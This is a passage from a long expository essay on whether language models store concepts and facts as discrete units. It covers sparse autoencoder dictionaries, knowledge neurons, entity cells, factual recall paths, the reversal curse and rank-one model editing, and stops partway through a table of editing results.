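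The evidence for a common cause comes from Meng and colleagues, who changed weights in GPT-J, an early open model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model usually gave the new answer when the question was reworded, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, because the edits sometimes failed on a paraphrase or changed unrelated facts, and because other researchers found that edits worked about as well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. Tacit knowledge is therefore also a matter of degree. It could give a model much of what a triple provides without a separate unit for the fact.

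### Errors in a reference work

An encyclopedia should be more accurate about capitals than its readers are. Marcus applies the same standard to reasoning in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. Responding in 2025 to the point that people also fail at long puzzles, he wrote that we invented computers to do reliably what we do badly. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, an excuse that does not apply to a machine with gigabytes of it.

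This objection is right as a point about engineering, and comparisons with human error don't answer it. Those comparisons help show whether a mind needs symbols, but someone checking a drug dose wants the correct number. Connectionists, though, don't have to claim that weights make a good reference work. A pharmacist with an excellent semantic memory still looks up the dose, and on Lampinen's account of symbols as outside tools, a model should do the same.

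Some connectionists have proposed giving neural networks an episodic memory. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) starts from the old finding that rats exploring a maze when they aren't thirsty will still run straight to the water later, when they are. Neural networks are bad at this kind of learning because training stores what helps with the current task, in a form suited to that task. A model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" may not be able to say who taught Aristotle, though it answers easily if the sentence is in the prompt. Models did better on many such tests when the researchers added a retrieval system that always supplied the relevant past experience. McClelland co-wrote the paper, and the retrieval system resembles the fast half of the two-part memory proposed in 1995. The network must still work out what follows from an experience, whereas a knowledge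 graph would break the experience into facts beforehand.

### Predictions for the five marks

Connectionists should expect many of the same failures as the critics, but with a particular pattern to them.

1. No unit should serve the canary alone. Damage should remove specific facts before general ones, and wrong answers should tend to be true of something similar.
2. Recall from the weights should depend on wording and direction, as the critics expect, but the same model should cope with rewording and reversal when the text is in front of it.
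3. A changed fact should spread to similar items in proportion to their similarity, whether or not it ought to. Sudden changes should do more harm than gradual training mixed with older material.
4. Models should reason better when the conclusion is believable, as people do. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports this pattern. Practice and written steps should bring models closer to the rule, without a point at which errors become impossible.
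5. The theory makes no firm prediction about ties to the world. In Rogers and McClelland's account of the brain, a concept's pattern joins up what separate areas record about colour, sound, movement and use. A model trained only on text has words about these things, and the theory doesn't settle whether that is enough.

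## Does a concept or a fact have a unit of its own?

Both connectionists and critics of transformers expect a language model to have no component that represents only the canary, unlike a knowledge graph, which has a "canary" node. Researchers have looked for such a component among neurons (the individual key-value pairs in an MLP layer) and among directions in the running vector. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, as expected from superposition, so researchers looking for concepts have concentrated on directions.

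### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the vectors of a finished language model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder takes the model's vector h and computes z, which has one number for each dictionary entry. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that entry's direction and adds the results to approximate h. Researchers call an entry a latent, since it may not match a real feature of the model.

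Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

Training minimizes both the reconstruction error and a penalty on activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few latents at a time. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in z. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers. Their dictionary with 49,152 latents used about 42 of them per token on average.

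The autoencoder isn't given a list of concepts, so researchers find out what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model summarise them. Many latents have a clear meaning, which makes them look a lot like nodes. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and close to it were latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco.

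### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary trained on the same model can split one concept into several. An early study found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, but a larger dictionary had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. If the number of concepts depends on the size of the dictionary, it is hard to say which dictionary shows the model's own units.

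Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "bird" and "canary", and represents a canary as the sum of the two. A dictionary with one latent for each direction uses both for a canary, each with an activity of 1, so the penalty is 2. Another dictionary could have a latent that points halfway between the two directions. This latent alone reconstructs the canary exactly with an activity of √2, so the penalty is 1.41. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "bird" latent is active for robins and sparrows but inactive for canaries. Anyone who treated that latent as a "bird" node would conclude that the model doesn't represent canaries as birds.

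Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because the right answer is always known. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers fit a probe to find the direction for a feature such as "starts with S", pick the latents that best detect the same letter, and count the words on which those latents fail. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

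Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if a latent covers something new, but gets worse if it only repeats what the smaller dictionary covers, because the same information is counted twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. These latents tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

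Larger dictionaries had the opposite fault, since many of their latents were compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents to see whether it could build them from a smaller set. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Compounds form because the penalty favours activating fewer latents at a time. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. If there are nine latents, one for each combination, each coloured shape activates only one. The evidence for compounds is incomplete, however, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

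### Does the dictionary depend on chance?

Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

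Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Together they covered much the same region of the vector space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided that region along different, arbitrary axes.

A dictionary can also reconstruct vectors well when more training data would still change its latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Reconstruction was only slightly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched latents in the 500-million-token dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

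These faults are a good reason not to treat latents as nodes, but a much weaker reason to think that the model has no units of its own, because they may come from the sparse dictionaries used to study it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that a dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. Such a dictionary can't have a "canary" latent that is active only alongside a "bird" latent, so splitting and absorption would appear even if the model stored a perfect hierarchy.

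### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue that much of the apparent instability should be expected if a model does have fixed units. They start from the linear representation hypothesis. They also assume that each vector uses at most K features from a much larger stock, and that the features' directions overlap little enough to be told apart.

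They then prove that this dictionary is unique if every combination of K features occurs. No other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K features each. A smaller dictionary can describe them exactly only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many features.

They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the scene. This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the descriptions are longer. Efficient vocabularies therefore tend towards the same basic words.

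A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. With the right sparsity, they should learn the most common features first, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested three predictions from their theorems on two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

| Prediction | Result |
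|---|---|
| Many features in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one | Of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger sizes |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard statistical method |
| Large enough dictionaries contain both general and specific features | Average recovery at every level of three hierarchies was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

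The third result bears most directly on splitting. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active for 88–100% of the inputs beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" covered all of the "ah" inputs but only 24–39% of the other groups, which now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent again covered 93–100% of each group, and each pair of letters also had its own latent. The drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents at once as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore be mostly a result of forcing the autoencoder to use too few latents at once.

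Dorrell's analysis and the theorems of Peng and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because they cover different kinds of dictionary. Dorrell's analysis implies that ever wider dictionaries keep dividing the data more finely, but it reaches this limit only for dictionaries of unrealistic size with a penalty on activity. The theorems cover dictionaries that have fewer latents than there are true features and are allowed to use a fixed number of them.

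The matching criterion was loose, since two directions counted as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Chance does not plausibly explain the matches, because random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can share a direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. Peng and colleagues also compared when the latents were active, and by that measure 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features persisted.

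More seriously, the uniqueness theorem requires every combination of features to occur, but the hierarchies at the core of a semantic memory rule some combinations out. Every canary is a bird, for example, so the "canary" feature never occurs without the "bird" feature. For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove only that a dictionary can recover when each feature is active. It may not recover the features' directions, because several sets of directions would fit equally well.

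The other reservation is that both models are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the running vectors inside language models next. The less encouraging results from GPT-2 and Gemma came from those vectors, so the 70% figure may not hold for them.

Even a perfect dictionary would only list concepts, without the links between them that make up facts.

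### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues made the first serious claim that single facts have their own units. They reported tracing a fact such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa) to between two and five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. When they set these neurons to zero, the right answer became less probable, while other words were largely unaffected.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching them off shifted the probabilities in the expected direction but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that often appears with plural nouns but doesn't require them. Niu and colleagues concluded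 that the neurons track which words tend to occur together, and that this doesn't amount to knowledge.

The weak effects are a bigger problem for the original claim than the question of what counts as knowledge. In tests on facts, changing the neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.66–47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data. The small number of neurons is also less impressive than it sounds, because Niu and colleagues' version of the search adjusts the threshold until two to five neurons remain.

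### Entity cells

Later work looked for units that each represent a person or place instead of a single fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (April 2026) reported single neurons that seem to do this, which they call entity cells. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that the brain might have one cell that responds only to your grandmother.

To find the cell for Donald Trump, they gave a model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each neuron's activity as z, its distance from its own average on 399 unrelated prompts, measured in standard deviations. The stability score is then

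$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron whose response averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 12 scores only 12. The score is therefore higher for neurons that respond strongly to the name whatever else the phrase is about.

Yona and colleagues did this for 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. To test whether the neurons mattered, they multiplied the activity of the Obama cell by −3. This cut a measure of recall about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, but left recall about Trump at 0.996. In similar tests, suppressing a cell substantially reduced recall of its own entity without disrupting the model in general for 131 of the 200 cells.

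In the opposite test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then switched on one entity's cell. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, and counted a success if the model's top five predictions included the first token of a correct answer. The model succeeded on 63.3% of the questions with the right cell, and on 1.8% with the average vector alone or with another entity's cell.

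The neurons also seem to respond to the entity more than to its spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. A version of the model trained further to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

Some entries in the published list count against a strict one-to-one match, though. Japan shares its cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Japan and the Empire of Japan could be considered one country at two times, but a city and a football club are different things. Since the search uses the last token of a name, some cells may respond to a word rather than an entity.

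The results were also much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test | Of these, cells that also restored recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the injected activity separately for each entity from nine settings, which they acknowledge may make the results look better than they are. They also tested only popular entities. The pattern may not extend to obscure ones, because the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have only about 114,000 neurons. If the model stores facts about a million people, places and films, those layers can't have a separate neuron for each.

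### The route to "German"

Two months later, Hail Hochman, Natalie Shapira and Yoav Goldberg (2026) published what looks like the opposite result in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They asked which layers have to process a name before a model can recall a fact about it. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

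They first looked for the layer at which the model finishes processing the name. They copied Merkel's vectors from one layer into all the later layers, so that those layers could not change them. The earliest layer they could copy from while the model still answered "German" is the end of the path.

Next, they tested whether the model needs every layer before that point. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Then they fed Merkel's starting vectors straight into a later layer and gave the skipped layers Gates's vectors. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need Merkel's information in the skipped layers. In the example, the vectors could jump to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and then from layer 4 to layer 8. The search continues until no layer can be removed from the path.

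To look for a backup, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end at the original point. They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of main path, counting the starting vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average layer at which main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
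| Facts with a different backup path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which backup path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen3 better than Llama, because two thirds of Llama's main paths skip nothing. The evidence for backups is strong in both models. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of the main path to the end of the backup still produced the right answer. This redundancy may help explain why edits to a fact can succeed in layers where it did not seem to be stored.

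The fact itself may not be spread over all the layers in a path. Some layers may only combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one person, which the model would have to do for any fact about her. Each step in a path is also a whole layer with thousands of neurons, so the method can't rule out that a single neuron accounts for most of the layer's effect. Hochman and colleagues add that they found the backups by interfering with the model, and that it is unclear whether the model uses them when it runs normally.

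### A way in to scattered facts

The two findings are compatible if a cell identifies the entity and later layers supply the facts. Yona and colleagues suggest this when they describe the cells as giving access to "distributed factual circuits". A book's index can likewise have a single entry for Obama even though the information about him is on fifty pages. This also fits the standard account of recall, in which MLP layers add attributes to a subject's vector step by step.

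Two results are some evidence against it. Hochman and colleagues found that Llama could reconstruct the entity's full name from the vectors along only 12.9% of main paths, and Qwen3 along only 9.1%. This is not decisive, because a vector might still identify Merkel well enough for later layers without letting the model spell out her name.

If a model has a backup route to most facts, why would suppressing one neuron block recall? Both routes may depend on that neuron, or the suppression test may have been too harsh. The test used a multiplier of −3, which makes the neuron write the reverse of its usual contribution at three times the strength. That could overwhelm a backup that would have worked if the neuron had been switched off. The test therefore shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall depends on it. The placeholder experiment avoids this problem and is the better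 evidence for entity cells.

The two teams' clearest results also come from different models. Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects in Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the models in which Hochman and colleagues traced their paths. The index may exist in Qwen2.5-7B but be largely absent from other models.

Even where an entity cell exists, it has only some of the functions of a node in a knowledge graph. Deleting the graph's link from Obama to his wife leaves the link to his birthplace intact, but suppressing the Obama cell affects recall of both facts, because the cell represents Obama rather than any one fact about him.

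## Does a fact stay the same when it is asked differently or changed?

Fabio Petroni and colleagues asked in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) whether a language model could serve as a database of facts. Where a database would take the query (Dante, born-in, X), a model can fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___". Their test, LAMA, consists of sentences with gaps like this one. Most later work used the part of LAMA that *BEAR* (2024) describes, which covers 41 relations from the online database Wikidata, each with a sentence template and up to 1,000 triples. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT, a Google model from 2018, ranked the right word first for 32.5% of these facts. The score fell to 23.3% when researchers left out the easy questions.

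These scores measure how many facts a model can produce from a particular sentence. In a well-designed database, every question about the capital of France leads to the same row, and changing that row changes every answer. Most of the evidence since 2023 suggests that a model's memory doesn't work this way.

### One fact in six formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used six formats to ask a model about 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments musicians play. The model had to continue a sentence, fill a gap, answer an open question, pick the right answer from a list, pick the wrong answer from a list, or judge a statement true or false.

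They followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training. Suppose the model can complete "The capital of France is" at checkpoint 20, and at checkpoint 35 it becomes competent at multiple-choice questions, meaning that it can answer them for a quarter of the facts. If both formats draw on one store, the model should get the multiple-choice question about France right by checkpoint 35. In general, the step E at which fact f emerges in format t should satisfy

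$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\text{any other format}),\ E(t)\big),$$

where E(t) is the step at which the model becomes competent at the format. This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that they could test, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters. Stricter and looser thresholds for counting a fact as retrieved gave failure rates between 33.5% and 50.9%.

These failures don't prove that the stores are separate, because a weak trace of "Paris" might be enough to pick it from a list but not to produce it. This probably explains some of the failures, since a model rarely carried over facts it could only recognise to the formats where it had to produce the answer. It doesn't explain all of them, because 6–24% of the facts that the model could already produce, depending on the format, did not carry over to true-or-false judgements by the predicted step.

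The stronger evidence comes from inside the models. For each fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a search to find a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needs for that fact in that format and for little else. They tested the sets on wordings the search had not used. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set for a country's official language cut accuracy in the target format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When they blanked out the country's name in the question, restoring only the set's activity recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. Results for three other models and four other relations were similar.

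The search was designed to find sets of weights that do not affect other formats, so it would favour separate weights wherever they exist. The experiment shows that models have format-specific weights for individual facts, but the formats may still share other weights.

Writing out a chain of thought seems to let a model use several of these sets. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the set for the format in use cut accuracy on the locations of landmarks by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11–31% with reasoning. Someone who wants to delete a fact therefore can't be sure it is gone after testing only one kind of question.

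### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of the largest commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied their behaviour. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and defined two terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in roughly its original setting. The prompt contains the article up to the point where the fact appears, and the model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. It has to get at least one of these tasks right in more than half of its attempts.
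- A model *knows* a fact if it can answer four questions about it without the article, each in more than half of its attempts. For the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions ask for the club and two ask for the band.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking (writing any reasoning before the answer). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models encoded but didn't know directly. It recovered no more than 20% of the facts they didn't encode, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

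The definitions account for part of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent questions would pass all four only 66% of the time. The definitions don't explain why rare facts are harder to recall, though. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

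Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions that followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural ones, and none showed a significant effect. This counts against the critics' prediction that recall should depend on wording. Their other prediction, that recall should depend on direction, has more support.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a failure in language models that they called the "reversal curse". They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could answer what Barrington had directed, but rarely who had directed the film.

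A grid of weights that stores a fact as a value multiplied by a key has the same limitation. Let d and f be vectors of length 1 for the director and the film, and suppose that they are nearly perpendicular:

$$W = f d^{\top}, \qquad W d = f\,(d\cdot d) = f, \qquad W f = f\,(d\cdot f) \approx 0.$$

Looking up the director returns the film, but looking up the film returns almost nothing. The grid still contains the information, since multiplying f by the transposed grid (with its rows and columns swapped) would return d. A database search from the other end does something similar, but a transformer only multiplies in one direction. To return the director from the film, it needs a second term, $d f^{\top}$, which training on the forward sentence doesn't supply. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that next-token training on "A is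 B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but never for predicting A after B.

The missing term can sometimes appear without any reversed sentences. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that included "Alice's husband is Bob". A simplified grid shows why this could help:

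| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Output: Alice** | 1 | ? |
| **Output: Bob** | 1 | 1 |

The fact about the husband fills the bottom left cell, and the statements about names fill the two cells on the diagonal. Training tends to produce grids with few independent patterns. Putting a 1 in the empty cell makes both rows the same, which is the simplest pattern. "Bob" then supports both "Alice" and "Bob", and the word "wife" in the question makes "Alice" the stronger answer. Without the statements about names, the simplest choice is to leave the cell empty.

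Ma and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, the extra sentences raised success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. So the reversal curse isn't an absolute limit of the architecture. However, the model still failed on half the reversed questions, and a database can answer them without the extra sentences.

### Names and the concepts behind them

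*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) traces the curse to the lack of a single representation for each concept. Wang and Sun trained standard transformers on invented facts. The training data included facts about one group of entities in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible. It included each fact about the other group in only one direction, and the models had to supply the reverse.

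When each entity had its own embedding, the models' average score was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first. The researchers then gave the entities two-part names, like a first name and a surname, in which each part also appeared in other entities' names. Accuracy on the reversed facts fell to 0.0%, regardless of the number of layers.

Wang and Sun suggest two causes. One is that a transformer represents the same entity inconsistently. It assembles "Mary Stone" in its lower layers when it reads the name, but represents her in its upper layers when it is about to produce it. Nothing in the design links the two representations, so a fact learned with one isn't available through the other.

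The other cause is entanglement. Suppose that two people have similar names, and that the layer that produces their vectors a and b has activity α for one and β for the other. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the changes that would most reduce the error for each person, a training step of size η changes a by

$$\Delta a = \eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 g_a + \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\, g_b.$$

The second term is zero only if the two patterns of activity don't overlap. Otherwise, learning about one person also shifts the representation of the other, much as the property "yellow" carried over from the canary to the robin.

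To test the first cause, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the vector of the next concept instead of its name. The models could then reverse many facts, but they did worse with more layers or more shared names, as would be expected from entanglement. Adding memory layers, which gave each name its own slot, improved the results, but only in models that already predicted concept vectors.

This is some of the best evidence that a memory benefits from a separate unit for each concept, because the same kind of transformer succeeded only when it had them. But the repair required the researchers to know where the concept vectors were, and the entities were artificial.

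### Two entries or one?

Training can reduce the curse without making the model store each fact as a single entry. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models trained to restore hidden parts of a sentence. On facts about invented celebrities, this training raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to 45.0%, and BERT reached 86.4% with a similar method. Accuracy fell to 0% if training never hid the celebrity's name, so in effect the models had to practise the reverse direction.

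Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity on a fact and its reverse, and found that the two were far apart. They also trained a linear probe to distinguish fact-reverse pairs from pairs of unrelated facts, using the difference between the two vectors in each pair. In Gemma, the probe couldn't tell them apart. Both results suggest that the model stores the two directions as separate entries, although a linear probe would miss a more complex link.

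Calderon and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from their multiple-choice questions. They infer that the models associate the two items in both directions but can't always recall the answer. When GPT-5 had to produce the answer without thinking, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones correctly. With options to choose from, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

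A simpler explanation is that offering "Oasis" as an option puts the band's name in the prompt, so the model can go forward from Oasis to the Boardwalk club and check whether the club matches the question. In the grid, the model is then using the lookup Wd, which works, instead of Wf, which doesn't. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. It may help in the same way, by letting the model write down candidates and test them.

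### Teaching a model a new answer

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an invented disease. All eight learned to judge statements about the facts before they could produce the answers. The researchers then replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training.

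The models gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to check a statement. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It is reasonable for some of the facts, because a disease can have two cures and the new training data included no evidence that the old one had stopped working.

A test on commercial models avoids this problem. Only one song can hold a given position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. This shows that they confuse facts that were true at different times, but not that an update caused the confusion.

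### Writing a fact into the weights

More training changes many weights at once. Model editing aims to change one fact and leave the rest alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second grid of an MLP layer as a store of values and keys, and solves for a small change that attaches a new value $v_*$ to the key $k_*$:

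$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^{\top}}{u\cdot k_*}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k_*.$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the value we want and the value the grid returns now. Multiplying this column of numbers by the row $u^{\top}$ gives a grid of rank one, which gives the method its name. C summarises the other keys in use by summing $kk^{\top}$ over a sample of them.

Suppose that the key for France is (1, 0) and the key for Spain is (0.6, 0.8), and that W returns exactly "Paris" and "Madrid". We want France to return "Lyon". Without the correction for other keys, u would be France's own key, and the edit would add (Lyon − Paris) multiplied by (1, 0). France would then return Lyon, but Spain would return

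$$\text{Madrid} + 0.6\,\text{Lyon} - 0.6\,\text{Paris}.$$

With C calculated from both keys, u is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with France's key is 1 and with Spain's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so Spain still returns exactly Madrid. An exact result is possible here because there are only two keys in two dimensions. With more facts than dimensions, no u is perpendicular to all the other keys, and C can only keep the total disturbance small.

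One example changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. The key is the layer's activity at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. The value is an output vector, found by search, that makes the model name Paris as the city but still continue "Space Needle is a" as before.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. After an edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when they rephrased the question. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the new answers more probable, but it lowered this figure to 10.3%.

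These impressive numbers were the main reason to think that a fact has a location that an editor can find. But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" didn't change which landmark the model gave for Seattle. Changing the landmark took a second edit, as one would expect if the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

### Editing in the wrong place

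Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching, to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then looked for where restoring the original vectors brought the answer back. In one example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits to 652 facts in GPT-J did not work best where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

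Hase and colleagues found little variation for tracing to explain, because the average success score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. That is surprising too, because if a fact were in one place, edits elsewhere should fail. They also tried erasing facts, where location ought to matter more, and tracing still explained almost no additional variation.

They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. This would fit the backup recall paths that Hochman and colleagues later found. A successful edit may therefore outweigh the old fact without removing it. If so, the old fact could resurface whenever a question takes another route through the model.

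### Consequences that don't follow

To change the same fact in a database, a programmer could write:

`UPDATE countries SET capital = 'Lyon' WHERE name = 'France'`

The command changes one cell in one row. A search for the country whose capital is Lyon now finds France, and any query that looks up France's capital as an intermediate step uses the new value. Spain's row does not change. Copies of a fact in other tables can still go out of date, so designers try to store each fact only once.

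Researchers call the further changes that follow from an edit its ripple effects. In 2024 Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a test of whether edited models make these changes. *SUIT* (2025) used it to test three methods on 100 single edits: its own, also called SUIT; MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers; and AlphaEdit, which restricts the change to directions that barely affect existing keys.

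| What should happen after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact also holds under the subject's other names | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
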